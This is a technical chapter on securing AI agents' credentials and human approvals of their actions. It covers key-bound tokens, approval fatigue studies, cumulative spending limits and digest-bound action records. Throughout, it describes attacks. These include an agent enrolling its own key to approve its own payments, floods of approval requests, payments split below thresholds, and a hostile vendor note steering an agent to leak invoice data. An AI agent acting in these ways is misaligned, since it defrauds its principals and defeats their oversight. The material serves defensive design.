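Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it, and agents leave tokens and similar secrets in configuration files and logs. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. Of these servers, 88% needed credentials, 53% relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Ganesan also describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by getting AI tools already installed there to search for them.

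In *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues tie a token to a private key so that a stolen token is useless on its own. When the agent requests a token, it signs a short proof with that key, and the login server puts a digest of the matching public key into the token. The agent then signs a new proof for every request it makes. Each proof contains the request's type and web address, the time, a unique number and a digest of the token. The bank verifies the signature and checks that the public key matches the digest in the token. A thief who has copied the token from a log can't produce the proof, so the bank rejects the request.

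The bank has to require the proof every time. A service that accepts both kinds of token must reject a key-bound token that arrives without a proof, but a service that has never implemented the standard would probably accept it as an ordinary token.

Storing the key in secure hardware prevents hostile code in the agent's own environment from copying it, but the code can still use the key to sign requests for as long as the agent is online. The code can also prepare proofs with future dates and take them elsewhere, unless the bank requires each proof to include a recent, unpredictable nonce. Fett and colleagues accept that no such measure fully protects a client that runs an attacker's code.

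The proof also doesn't cover the body of the request, which contains the amount and the account number. The encrypted connection protects the body from outsiders on the way to the bank, but it doesn't stop the agent from entering the wrong account number.

### The Agent Authenticator proposal

Ganesan's design, published in November 2026, combines several of these measures and adds a person's signature. It gives agents something close to passkeys. An ordinary passkey needs a human gesture each time it is used, which an agent working alone can't make.

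A separate program, the authenticator, controls the keys, which are in secure hardware, and the model never receives them. Each agent has a different key for each service, so a signature made for the bank won't work at the mail provider. The model also can't choose which service a signature is for, because the software that runs the agent reads the address from the live connection, much as a browser does for a person's passkey.

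Before the agent can use a key, a person signs a standing grant called a mandate. It identifies the agent's key and specifies which services and actions are permitted, which actions need fresh approval, when the mandate expires, and whether the agent may delegate. The authenticator shows the draft in plain language, and the person signs its digest with an ordinary passkey. If the agent may delegate, the sub-agent's mandate can cover only services and actions in the original mandate and can't outlast it. Token exchange, by contrast, leaves such limits to local policy.

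Routine requests need only the mandate. If Dana's mandate lists payments as needing approval, the authenticator sends a summary of the payment to her phone, and her passkey signs a digest of the complete request, including the service's challenge and a counter that increases with each use. Two separate marks in the request let the bank tell whether the agent acted within its mandate and whether a person approved this particular action. After checking everything, the bank issues a short-lived, key-bound token. The key-bound proof doesn't cover the request body, so the bank must still compare the payment it receives with the one Dana approved.

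Nobody has built the whole system yet. Ganesan reports no measurements of security, speed or use. The security analysis is an informal argument, though machine-checked proofs are planned. Ganesan concludes that the design would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two, but this is the designer's own judgement from reading the incident reports.

The weakest point is probably the laptop. Most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, so the authenticator relies on a software check that it launched the program itself. An attacker with administrator rights on the laptop can defeat that check, and could presumably also change the summary that goes to Dana's phone. ASU avoids the problem by running its gateway on a different machine from the agent. Even on a laptop, the Agent Authenticator would still be a large improvement on a password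 in a text file.

### Enrolling the approver

In all of these designs, the service identifies an approver by a public key it has on file, so it needs a way to learn that key. Ganesan's mandate relies on a passkey that the service already associates with Dana, and token exchange relies on her existing login.

Suppose that Dana has an account at a gateway but has never registered a phone, and that the gateway accepts a first passkey from anyone logged in as her. If her agent is logged in as her, it could register its own key as hers and approve its own payments, and every signature would verify. Kodathala and colleagues call this enrolment squatting. In their tests ASU withstood the attack, but none of the other designs they examined had a comparable enrolment step to attack, so the tests give little evidence of how common the weakness is. The gateway in this example lacks independent proof,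 at enrolment, that the key belongs to Dana. Attestation from the phone's maker can't supply that proof, because it shows that the hardware is genuine but not who owns it.

A one-time enrolment token fixes this. An authorised person, such as a bank clerk or the firm's administrator, checks Dana's identity and gives her a long random code, and the gateway refuses to register a first passkey without it. The code should work only once, only for her account, and only for a short time. Emailing it to her would repeat the mistake in Circle's wallets, where the agent could read the owner's email. Handing it over in person or sending it by post avoids that, provided Dana types it into her phone and not into a browser that the agent operates.

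Making the code single-use also helps Dana detect misuse. If she enters her code and the gateway reports that it has already been used, she knows that another key is registered in her name. The gateway should then suspend approvals on the account until a person has resolved the problem. It should also refuse any action that needs approval while no device is enrolled, because accepting a "yes" in the agent's chat instead would defeat the purpose of separating the identities.

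Once Dana has enrolled one device, the gateway can require approval from that device before enrolling another. Replacing a lost device, especially an administrator's, needs proof as strong as that required for the first enrolment.

The gateway must also prevent the agent from using its credentials to give approvals. ASU gives the agent a session token for requesting actions and refuses that token at every address used for approval. In a larger firm, the bank would then record three identities for one payment: Dana as principal, the invoice session as actor and a finance manager as approver. A simple rule can require that the actor and the approver differ.

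### When a proven identity misleads

Proof of identity can do harm if a model treats it as a reason to agree. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that divide a job among sub-agents. The main agent, or orchestrator, chose from four sub-agents. In most tasks it saw a label on each one showing its model, whether that model was top-tier or cheaper, or whether it belonged to the orchestrator's own model family. One sub-agent had a risky private goal, such as ignoring a danger or following an attacker's instructions, and the other three served the user.

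The labels strongly influenced the orchestrators, which obtained the risky sub-agent's answer in 25.9% of tasks with truthful family labels and in 74.6% with the labels reversed. The labels may not explain the whole increase, because the models behind them also changed in the paper's example comparisons. Orchestrators still acted on the risky answer in 72% of cases on average when another sub-agent contradicted it.

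An attacker can forge labels, so the researchers tested proving them genuine. They used one orchestrator, MiniMax-M3, in three harnesses, the programs that run a model and connect it to tools. They also tested hiding the labels altogether. The table gives the harm score for the system's final state, where higher is worse.

| Harness | Ordinary labels | Labels proved genuine | Labels hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
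| OpenCode | 17.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 16.9 | 14.4 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 23.4 | 22.1 |

Harm rose in all three harnesses when the labels came with proof, though the change in OpenClaw is too small to mean much. Under OpenCode and Pi, however, the orchestrator overlooked risks less often with proof than without it. Hiding the labels improved 20 of the 24 scores compared, but final harm, the score an owner would care about most, fell only in OpenClaw. A language model assigned the scores, and its harm ratings agreed fairly well with experts' ratings on a sample of 96 runs. Because the study tested only one orchestrator, its result is more a warning than a measured effect.

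Mao and colleagues say the increase occurred because proof leaves the label in view and makes it more believable. That is plausible, but there is also a simpler reason why proof could not have helped much. The risky sub-agent could run exactly the model its label named and still be dangerous because of its goal, which no certificate of identity covers.

Unlike the orchestrator, the bank's software uses the verified identifier of Dana's invoice session to look up what that session may do and to record what it did. A false identifier would make both the lookup and the record wrong. A model that judges whether a request makes sense doesn't need the identifier for either purpose, and may treat a verified name as a recommendation. It seems safer to give the identifiers to the gateway and leave them out of what a model approver reads, except where identity is part of the decision. Mao and colleagues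 tested choices among sub-agents, not approvals, so somebody would have to test this arrangement before relying on it.

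## Deciding which actions need approval and how often to ask

Once a gateway can tell Dana from her agent, it still has to decide when to ask for her approval. If it asks too rarely, harmful actions go through without anyone seeing them. If it asks too often, Dana may start approving without reading, which makes her approval weak evidence of what she wanted.

### Allowed, refused or needing approval

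A gateway can carry out a request, refuse it or ask someone. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore regulator, recommends asking before actions that are irreversible, carry high stakes or depart from the agent's usual behaviour. It also suggests letting users set an amount above which a purchase needs their approval. For Dana's firm, the rules might look like this:

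| Requested action | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read an invoice | Allow | It changes nothing and sends nothing outside |
| Move a meeting in Dana's calendar | Allow | Dana can move it back |
| Pay a known supplier 30 euros | Allow | The sum is below the firm's 50-euro threshold |
| Pay Alder 480 euros | Ask | The sum is above the threshold |
| Email a price list to a new address | Ask | The recipient is an outsider, and nobody can recall the email |
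| Permanently delete last year's invoices | Ask | Nobody can undo it |
| Raise the agent's own payment limit | Refuse | It would weaken the other rules |

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, treats reversible work similarly. In its "auto mode," an automated check replaces most approval prompts. According to Anthropic's 2026 engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent can read files and edit those in the current project without even that check, because programmers can review the edits through version control. Reading can still cause harm, since an agent can later leak what it has read, so private messages and bank records may need a stricter rule than invoices.

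Changes to an agent's permissions need the strictest controls, because an agent that can raise its own limits can get around every other rule. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies, recommends prohibiting agents from changing their own privileges. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for agents, requires a human to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions. A firm can follow both by having an administrator make these changes.

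The gateway should use facts it can verify to decide which requests need approval. In one of the ASU tests, the policy let the agent write to its memory without approval if a user had asked for it. The gateway had no record of its own to check, so the agent only had to claim that a user had asked. A command's name is also not enough to show what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a routine-looking command that runs a setup script, so approving the command permits whatever code the script contains. ASU always asks for approval before using a tool whose inputs nobody has defined in advance.

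Relying on a language model to classify actions is risky. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had a model classify 120 tools from their descriptions, then simulated a ban on each kind of action. The bans missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped. Asking a person whenever the model was unsure reduced that to 11%, but the model was confident about most of its mistakes. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the error rate on ordinary ones may be lower.

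### What a 93% approval rate shows

By default, Claude Code used to ask before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and attributes part of the problem to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A 93% approval rate shows that refusals were rare, but not whether people read the prompts. If 93 of every 100 requests were for actions the user wanted, a careful user would approve exactly those 93, but a careless user could also approve 93, including some unwanted ones. Measuring attention requires including requests that a careful person would refuse.

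Anthropic later commissioned such a test, described in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

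That drop is what fatigue would produce, although people who click quickly may also be more likely to reach 50 prompts. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so people may be more alert in their own work. Anthropic was also making the case for auto mode. Still, the result is much stronger evidence of inattention than the 93% figure or the 97% in Anthropic's later post. The same post reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. Some of them may want a different approach, but they evidently don't approve every plan automatically.

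Too many prompts can also lead people to turn them off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of file incidents involving agents. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and automatic approval played a part in 80 of those 105. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that someone who keeps clicking "allow" may be doing so out of habit or a need to get on with their work. A product therefore shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a standing grant without asking the user for one.

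People do not necessarily answer approval prompts more carefully when they get fewer of them. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group decided on every action. Another first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

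The rule-setters chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. They averaged 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they approved 67% of the out-of-task actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Some of this gap could arise because people who chose "never" no longer saw those requests. But the rule-setters also blocked fewer out-of-task actions overall, about 40% compared with about 60% in the other group, even counting everything their "never" rules stopped. Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't show which feature made the difference.

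Kodathala and colleagues simulated the trade-off by assuming that each prompt in a ten-task session made the approver more likely to accept the next one. Under their central assumption, attacks succeeded in 35% of sessions when the gateway required approval for every action and in 62% when it required none. Requiring approval only for amounts and new payees reduced this to 31%, but 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions that the gateway then allowed without a prompt. The ranking changed with the assumed strength of fatigue, so a firm can't use these figures to decide how often to ask, but they do show that removing a prompt is safe only if the action it covered is harmless.

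### Limiting floods of requests

An attacker can also cause fatigue on purpose. Some login systems send a prompt to the user's phone after someone enters the right password. A thief who has the password can trigger prompts until the user accepts one, so many services now also make the user enter a number shown on the login screen. A compromised agent can similarly send approval requests until the user accepts one.

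Kodathala and colleagues tested this with up to 30 different harmful requests in one session. A simulated approver checked the main details of each card and missed differences at assumed rates. Without limits, the attack succeeded every time. With limits, it succeeded in 45% to 60% of trials. ASU's default limits are:

- one pending request per session, with identical retries merged
- six calls per minute in each session
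- three pending requests per user across all sessions
- a lockout after three denials

Many attacks still succeed despite limits on requests because each remaining request depends on how well the approver can spot a bad one. If an approver wrongly accepts each harmful request with probability *p*, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an approver who misses one in five, that chance is 99.9% over 30 requests and 49% over the three that a lockout permits. To bring it down to 5% over three requests, the approver could miss no more than about 1.7% of harmful requests.

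A lockout that ends when the agent opens a new session would give the attacker three more chances. Someone should find out why the denials happened before lifting the lockout. The flooding test used only one session, so it didn't test the limit across sessions.

Developers can't assume that their software limits approval requests. Kodathala and colleagues examined agent runtimes, the programs that run agents and pause them for approval. They could measure flooding in seven runtimes, and none of these capped or slowed requests within a run. In five of them, a single turn of the model created 20 pending approvals. A company that knows these limits are missing can add its own around the runtime.

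### Small payments that add up

An approval threshold for single payments also needs a limit on their total. Suppose a gateway requires approval for any payment above 50 dollars, and a compromised agent keeps sending 45 dollars to a known supplier. Every payment goes through without approval because the gateway checks each one separately.

ASU's default policy also requires fresh approval once a user's actions within ten minutes, other than reading, exceed five in number or 200 dollars in total. Four payments of 45 dollars come to 180, so they pass. The fifth would bring the total to 225, so the gateway stops it and asks the user, even if a standing grant would otherwise cover it. In the ASU tests, an agent tried to move 500 dollars in ten payments of 50. It always succeeded without the cumulative limit and never with it.

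The total has to cover all spending for the right person or account. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026), which analyses rules that an agent can break through individually permitted steps, points out that the relevant events may be spread over several sessions. If the count restarts with each session or sub-agent, the limit no longer controls what the user spends. Google's Agent Payments Protocol leaves the company that adopts it to keep the running total. Kodathala and colleagues found that, in the protocol's reference code, two payments could each pass the check against a shared budget if the company did not store and add up earlier spending.

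Payments submitted at the same time can also exceed the limit without triggering approval. Suppose the agent has spent 135 dollars and submits two more payments of 45 dollars at once. If the gateway checks both against the old total, each appears to bring it to 180, and both pass. The *AESP* design prevents this by checking the limit and reserving the money in one step, with no other request processed in between. The second payment is then checked against a total of 180, which it would raise to 225, so it needs approval.

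A ten-minute limit does little against a patient attacker, who can still take 1,080 dollars an hour by making four 45-dollar payments every ten minutes. The gateway therefore also needs daily and perhaps monthly limits. When it requests approval, it should show the earlier payments, because a fifth request for 45 dollars looks ordinary on its own.

### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

A permitted action can also cause harm because of an earlier step, even when no total is involved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. A hostile note from a vendor leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and tool are permitted and the file name looks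 normal, but the report contains data the user said not to send.

Hossain and colleagues address this with the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen that shows what the next action would complete. It displays the wording of the user's original restriction, along with the exact file and recipient. Above the buttons, it shows that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. The approver can open the recorded events behind that statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the approver still has to compare it with the restriction.

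The researchers tested four screens with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged six harmful and six harmless requests, making 960 decisions in all.

| What the approver saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
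| Details, user's restriction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving approvers more information. The ledger contained the same facts as the full log, so comparing the two isolates the effect of organising those facts. After adjustment, the ledger reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have been no better than the log. Where a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, volunteers approved seven of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

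Half of the requests in the study were harmful, which would be very unusual at work. People who see a harmful request once a month may read the ledger less carefully. The ledger also took volunteers about twice as long as the short description, and they found it more demanding. The extra time and effort are reasonable for an occasional important decision, but hardly for hundreds of prompts a day.

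The ledger depends on a monitor that records what the agent does. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to everything used to make it, so the report stays linked to the invoice rows whatever the file is called. The monitor then classifies the next action as allowed, a violation or unknown. In a separate test, it identified 107 of 120 violations. When a gate blocked both violations and unknowns, two small open models carried out harmful actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attack runs, down from 52 and 58. Each model also completed four fewer harmless tasks with the gate, down from 104 and 110.

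These results come from tests with a complete record. When the researchers removed part of it, the monitor caught only 64% of violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 86%, and the gate blocked so many unknown cases that only 77% of harmless tasks finished. Hossain and colleagues suggest letting the gate keep blocking clear violations by itself and sending unknown cases to a person, with a note of what evidence is missing.

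## Writing down the exact target and scope

When the gateway asks Dana about Alder's invoice, it needs a description of the payment that her phone can sign and the bank can check. "Pay Alder for the invoice" doesn't specify the receiving account or the amount. An action record puts each of these details in its own field, and Dana's approval covers exactly what those fields contain.

### From a request to an action record

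The agent's request gives an operation, an account, an amount and a currency. The gateway adds the other fields. It takes the principal, agent and session from the token it has verified, so the agent can't claim to be working for another customer. It sets the expiry by its own clock.

```json
{
  "principal": "bank-login/customer-20417",
  "agent": "firm-agents/invoice-agent",
  "session": "session-8831",
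  "operation": "payments.create",
  "payee_account": "DE02100100109307118603",
  "amount": "480.00",
  "currency": "EUR",
  "expires": "2026-12-04T14:30:00Z"
}
```

The customer and session are those in Dana's token. An ordinary approval allows one execution, so the record has no field for the number of uses. The expiry should be short. For example, lecture slides from UT Austin show an approval that lasts 15 minutes.

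Other designs record more. ASU adds the time of issue, a class of action such as "read", "delete" or "pay", and a list of every target. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) also ties the authorisation to one version of the policy by recording which version applied.

### Standard form and digest

A digest depends on every byte, but this record is in JSON, which allows many ways to write the same data. One program might list the amount first and another the principal, so their digests would differ even though the payment was the same.

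Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, in *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)*, published as RFC 8785, define a single form for each piece of JSON data. A program removes the spaces between elements and sorts the field names, including those inside nested objects. It leaves lists in their original order, writes numbers and special characters by fixed rules, and encodes the result as UTF-8. Dana's record becomes one line, wrapped here to fit the page:

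```text
{"agent":"firm-agents/invoice-agent","amount":"480.00",
"currency":"EUR","expires":"2026-12-04T14:30:00Z",
"operation":"payments.create",
"payee_account":"DE02100100109307118603",
"principal":"bank-login/customer-20417","session":"session-8831"}
```

The hash function SHA-256 processes this line in blocks of 64 bytes and produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits. This short Python program computes one digest for Dana's record and another for the same record with a different account:

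```python
import hashlib, json

def digest(record):
    line = json.dumps(record, sort_keys=True,
                      separators=(",", ":"), ensure_ascii=False)
    return hashlib.sha256(line.encode("utf-8")).hexdigest()

approved = {
    "principal": "bank-login/customer-20417",
    "agent": "firm-agents/invoice-agent",
    "session": "session-8831",
    "operation": "payments.create",
    "payee_account": "DE02100100109307118603",
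    "amount": "480.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "expires": "2026-12-04T14:30:00Z",
}
changed = {**approved, "payee_account": "DE40100100103307118608"}

assert digest(approved) != digest(changed)
```

The last line would stop the program if the digests were equal, but they differ. Changing one character alters about half of the 256 bits on average.

Python's ordinary JSON function works here because every value is plain text in basic Latin characters. IETF's *Action Reference* (2026), a draft format for identifying agents' actions, notes that such functions match RFC 8785 only for simple inputs like these. A gateway that handles arbitrary data needs a full implementation of RFC 8785.

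A digest protects only the fields it covers. The same draft computes its identifier from the type of action, the agent, the scope and the time. The agent could change the account without changing the identifier unless the scope field contained Alder's account number. Such an identifier can help someone find an action in a log, but it covers too few fields for an approval.

### Choosing the fields

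Each field needs a declared type, and JSON's number type is a poor choice for money and account numbers. RFC 8785 treats numbers as double-precision values, which can't represent every integer above about nine quadrillion. If a program reads the account number 9007199254740993 as a JSON number, it rounds the last digit down to 2, so two different accounts have the same digest. RFC 8785 recommends writing such values as text, which also preserves leading zeros.

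The gateway should refuse any request containing an argument that the operation's definition doesn't include. Otherwise an agent could add an argument that the gateway ignores but the bank acts on. ASU also permits only one amount and one currency per request and never adds amounts together. If a gateway summed every field that looked like an amount, a negative figure could offset the real payment and bring the total below the approval threshold.

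Every recipient must count as a target, including anyone on blind copy. ASU treats every recipient, account, web address and file path as a target, and checks separately whether each recipient is new. If an address is a mailing list, the record should list its members, because somebody may add a member after the approval.

File paths can also mislead. The path `reports/../private/payroll.csv` seems to point into the reports folder but leads to a private one. A symbolic link, a file that redirects to another file, can mislead too. Before computing the digest, ASU converts each path to its full form and, when the gateway's own machine executes the action, follows any links.

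The record excludes the agent's explanation. ASU can show the explanation to the approver as untrusted text, but the digest covers only the action, so persuasive wording can't change what the approval permits.

Some values have to come from untrusted text. For example, Dana's agent reads Alder's account number in an invoice written by somebody outside the firm. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives every field its own rule about who may fill it. Trusted code can extract a value from an untrusted document, validate it and release it for one named field. Dana's firm could use such code to compare the invoice's account number with the supplier list and release it only as the payee account. The words "already approved" in the same invoice could never fill a field that records approval.

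Some text that an action carries, such as a patch, a database query or a configuration file, can change what a system does, so Santos-Grueiro's gate requires separate authorisation of its exact effect. In 400 trials with a coding agent, the gate let no unauthorised field, effect or call through, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks. These results support the gate's enforcement of a policy, but they don't show that a policy written by someone else would contain the right rules.

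### When two programs read the same request differently

A gateway and a bank can receive the same text and interpret it differently. Suppose a request contains the field `payee_account` twice, with a different account each time. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the gateway keeps the first, Dana approves a payment to Alder, but a bank that keeps the last pays someone else. RFC 8785 forbids repeated field names, and a gateway should reject a request that contains them instead of picking a value.

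Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández distinguish two results of inconsistent encoding. Requests with the same meaning can get different digests, which usually blocks a legitimate payment, an annoying but safe failure. Differently written requests can also leave it unclear what somebody authorised, which can let through a payment that nobody approved.

Standard form can't prevent all such disagreements, because it standardises how programs write data, not what the data means. The texts "480.00" and "480.0" describe the same amount but give different digests. Even "é" has two encodings that look identical, and RFC 8785 deliberately leaves both as they are. The gateway therefore has to normalise values first. ASU puts email addresses in lower case, converts international domain names to a standard encoding, and stores a command as a list of separate arguments so that no later program can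 misread where one argument ends.

Normalising can remove important information. ASU reduces a web address to its protocol, host, port and path, which drops the part after a question mark. That part can carry private data or an instruction, so a gateway that leaves it out of the record must also leave it out of the request it sends.

Ambiguity can return when the gateway combines the digest with other data for Dana's phone to sign. If a program simply joins an approval number and a nonce, approval 12 with nonce 345 produces the same text as approval 123 with nonce 45. ASU avoids this by putting the approval's identifier, the nonce and the digest into separate named fields, converting them to standard form and hashing the result, so the phone signs a challenge that can correspond to only one combination of these values.

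### Dynamic linking in European payment law

The European Commission's 2018 regulation requires a payment code to be tied to two of the fields in Dana's record, the amount and the payee, but doesn't prescribe how. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that the code doesn't have to be computed on the payer's device. A bank could meet the requirement by signing a digest or by storing the amount and payee on its own server with a code that works only for that combination.

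The rule is looser for batches. When a payer approves several payments together, the code must be specific to the total and to the payees, but the regulation doesn't mention the amount for each payee. Suppose Dana approves 480 euros for Alder and 20 euros for another supplier, Birch. If somebody swapped the two amounts, the total and payees would stay the same, so the article, read literally, would not require the code to become invalid. A digest of a record that listed each account with its amount would change with the swap.

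One batch file may contain thousands of account numbers, a practical difficulty raised in a question submitted to the EBA. A system can still compute a digest of the file, which has the same length for one payment or ten thousand, but getting a person to check ten thousand lines is much harder. A firm could compare the file automatically with its supplier records and have the approver examine only the new or changed accounts.

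When a payer consents to a shop blocking a certain sum on their card, the code must be specific to that sum.

The replacement for these rules is close to adoption. Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026) reports that EU member states' ambassadors approved the political agreement in April 2026. According to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the new Payment Services Regulation will generally apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its rules on verifying payees after 27 months. Banks must therefore still follow the 2018 rules on dynamic linking.

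Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* reports that authentication methods will have to be free of charge and must not depend solely on a smartphone. A European bank that adopts phone passkeys for approving agents' payments will therefore need to offer an alternative. The agent must not have access to that alternative either, or it could use it to bypass the phone.

### Rich Authorization Requests

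The token that represented Dana and her agent had a `scope` field with the single permission `payments.create`. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, published as RFC 9396, add a field called `authorization_details` that can describe the payment itself. In the layout of their own example, which is also where the account numbers in this section come from, Dana's payment would look like this:

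```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00"},
  "creditorName": "Alder",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "DE02100100109307118603"}
}]
```

The login server shows these details to Dana, asks for her consent and makes the approved version available to the bank's payment service. The login server must reject details that contain an unknown type or field, have a value of the wrong type or lack a required field. This closed list of types and fields is a large improvement on `payments.create`, and an action record needs the same kind of list.

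The standard still lacks several things needed to approve an agent's action. It defines no digest for Dana to sign, so the evidence of her consent is the token from the login server. None of its common fields limits the number of uses, so the bank has to define that limit for payments. A request can also change as it travels through the user's browser. When such a change would matter, Lodderstedt and colleagues require the request to be signed or sent directly to the login server first.

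The login server may also add details while it asks for consent. For example, Dana might choose which of the firm's accounts the payment comes from. If she also signs a digest, the gateway must compute it after she chooses, because a digest of the original request would omit the account she selected.

Grouping permissions in one object can grant more than the designer intended. If an object lists reading and writing as actions, and contacts and photos as data, it requests all four combinations. An agent that only has to read contacts and write photos should send two separate objects.

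RFC 9396 has no general method for deciding whether one request exceeds another, since the meaning of each field depends on the service. It also doesn't give programs a way to look up which fields a type requires. The draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes one. For now, whoever connects a gateway to a bank has to agree on the fields with that bank and write the rules for comparing them.

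### Two agent designs compared

Kodathala and colleagues tested two existing designs that tie approvals to specific actions. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses mandates, which are signed statements of what the user permits. A user who is present signs the contents of a particular shopping cart, while one who will be absent can sign an open mandate that limits what the agent may buy later. The tests used version 0.2.0 of the protocol's reference code.

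Microsoft's design, part of its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit for controlling agents as they run, computes a digest of the complete action and compares it again before execution. Any extra field changes the digest. Each approval works once, and a language model's advice can't replace a human decision where the policy requires one.

| | Agent Payments Protocol | Microsoft's action-bound approval |
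|---|---|---|
| What the approval covers | The terms of a purchase | The whole action |
| Approver signs those details | Yes | No |
| Payee or target | Matched by merchant identifier | Included in the digest |
| Main gap in the record | Running total left to the integrator | Decimals in a non-standard form |

In tests, both designs rejected every attempt to substitute a different payee or action. The payment protocol also stores each amount as a single integer, so there is no second amount to cancel it and no decimal point to interpret.

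Its weakness is that it leaves the integrator to keep a running total of spending. If the integrator doesn't keep one, an agent can overspend the budget in an open mandate while the mandate's signature remains valid.

Another program may fail to verify a digest from Microsoft's toolkit because the toolkit writes decimals as Python does, not as RFC 8785 requires. The difference is noted in the toolkit's documentation. For instance, Python writes 480.0, while RFC 8785 requires 480. In the tests, three of five sample decimals would have given a different digest in a verifier written in another language.

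An attacker gains little from this mismatch, because it causes a refusal and doesn't make two different payments look the same. But a bank that keeps rejecting valid approvals may be tempted to relax the check, which would be a security problem. Writing amounts as text, or as a whole number of cents, avoids the mismatch.

Microsoft's design is the better model for a general gateway because it covers emails and file changes as well as purchases. The payment protocol provides stronger evidence of consent because the user signs the terms. ASU combines the whole-action digest with the user's signature, but the same people who designed it also designed and ran the tests. They tested locally on particular versions, and later releases may behave differently.

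### Standing grants

If Alder sends three invoices in an afternoon, Dana may prefer to give a standing grant. The record then has to specify which fields may vary and by how much. In ASU, she approves the first payment and ticks "allow similar". The gateway, not the agent, then builds the grant from the payment she has just seen. Her phone signs a challenge that includes the grant's digest as well as the payment's. Her grant might contain these limits:

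| Field | What the grant permits |
|---|---|
| Operation, payee account and currency | Exactly as in the approved payment |
| Amount of each payment | Up to 480 euros |
| Number of payments | Three |
| Total | 1,000 euros |
| Session | Only session 8831 |
| Expiry | 18:00 the same day |

Payments of 480 and 400 euros would go through and bring the total to 880. A third payment of 150 euros is below the per-payment limit, but it would raise the total to 1,030, so the gateway would request Dana's approval again. A one-euro payment to a different account would also need new approval.

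ASU lets only two kinds of field vary: amounts, up to a cap, and free text, up to a maximum length. Recipients, accounts, file paths and web addresses stay fixed. That seems the right default, because changing the recipient usually changes the action. Free text is still a risk, because a grant to send status emails to one colleague would also let a compromised agent send that colleague private information, as long as the message was short enough. Kodathala and colleagues' formal proof of the grant limits doesn't cover these text fields.

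In simulations testing ASU, an agent tried to use a grant for status emails to write to a new recipient. When approvals weren't tied to particular actions, the agent succeeded every time. With ASU, it never succeeded against a simulated approver who checked the main details but missed some differences. Without grants, the same approver saw the new email as an ordinary request and wrongly accepted it 20% of the time.

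Grants had the opposite effect on a simulated approver who accepted 30% of requests without reading them. The attack's success rate rose from 30% to 70%, because one careless approval could cover later actions. These rates follow from assumptions about how people behave, but the mechanism is real enough to justify keeping grants narrow in scope and short in duration, and asking for more attention when someone creates one.

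European law has comparable exceptions from strong authentication, subject to general fraud monitoring in the first two cases:

- **Trusted payees.** The payer authenticates when adding a payee to a list, and the bank may then skip the step for payments to that payee.
- **Recurring payments.** The payer authenticates for the first payment in a series with the same payee and amount.
- **Small remote payments.** The bank may skip authentication for up to 30 euros at a time, until the payments since the last authentication exceed either 100 euros in total or five in number.

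The exception for trusted payees sets no maximum amount. If Alder were on Dana's list, her bank could accept a payment of 4,800 euros from her login without asking for a code. A firm that lets an agent make payments should therefore enforce its own grant at the gateway, even where the bank requires less.

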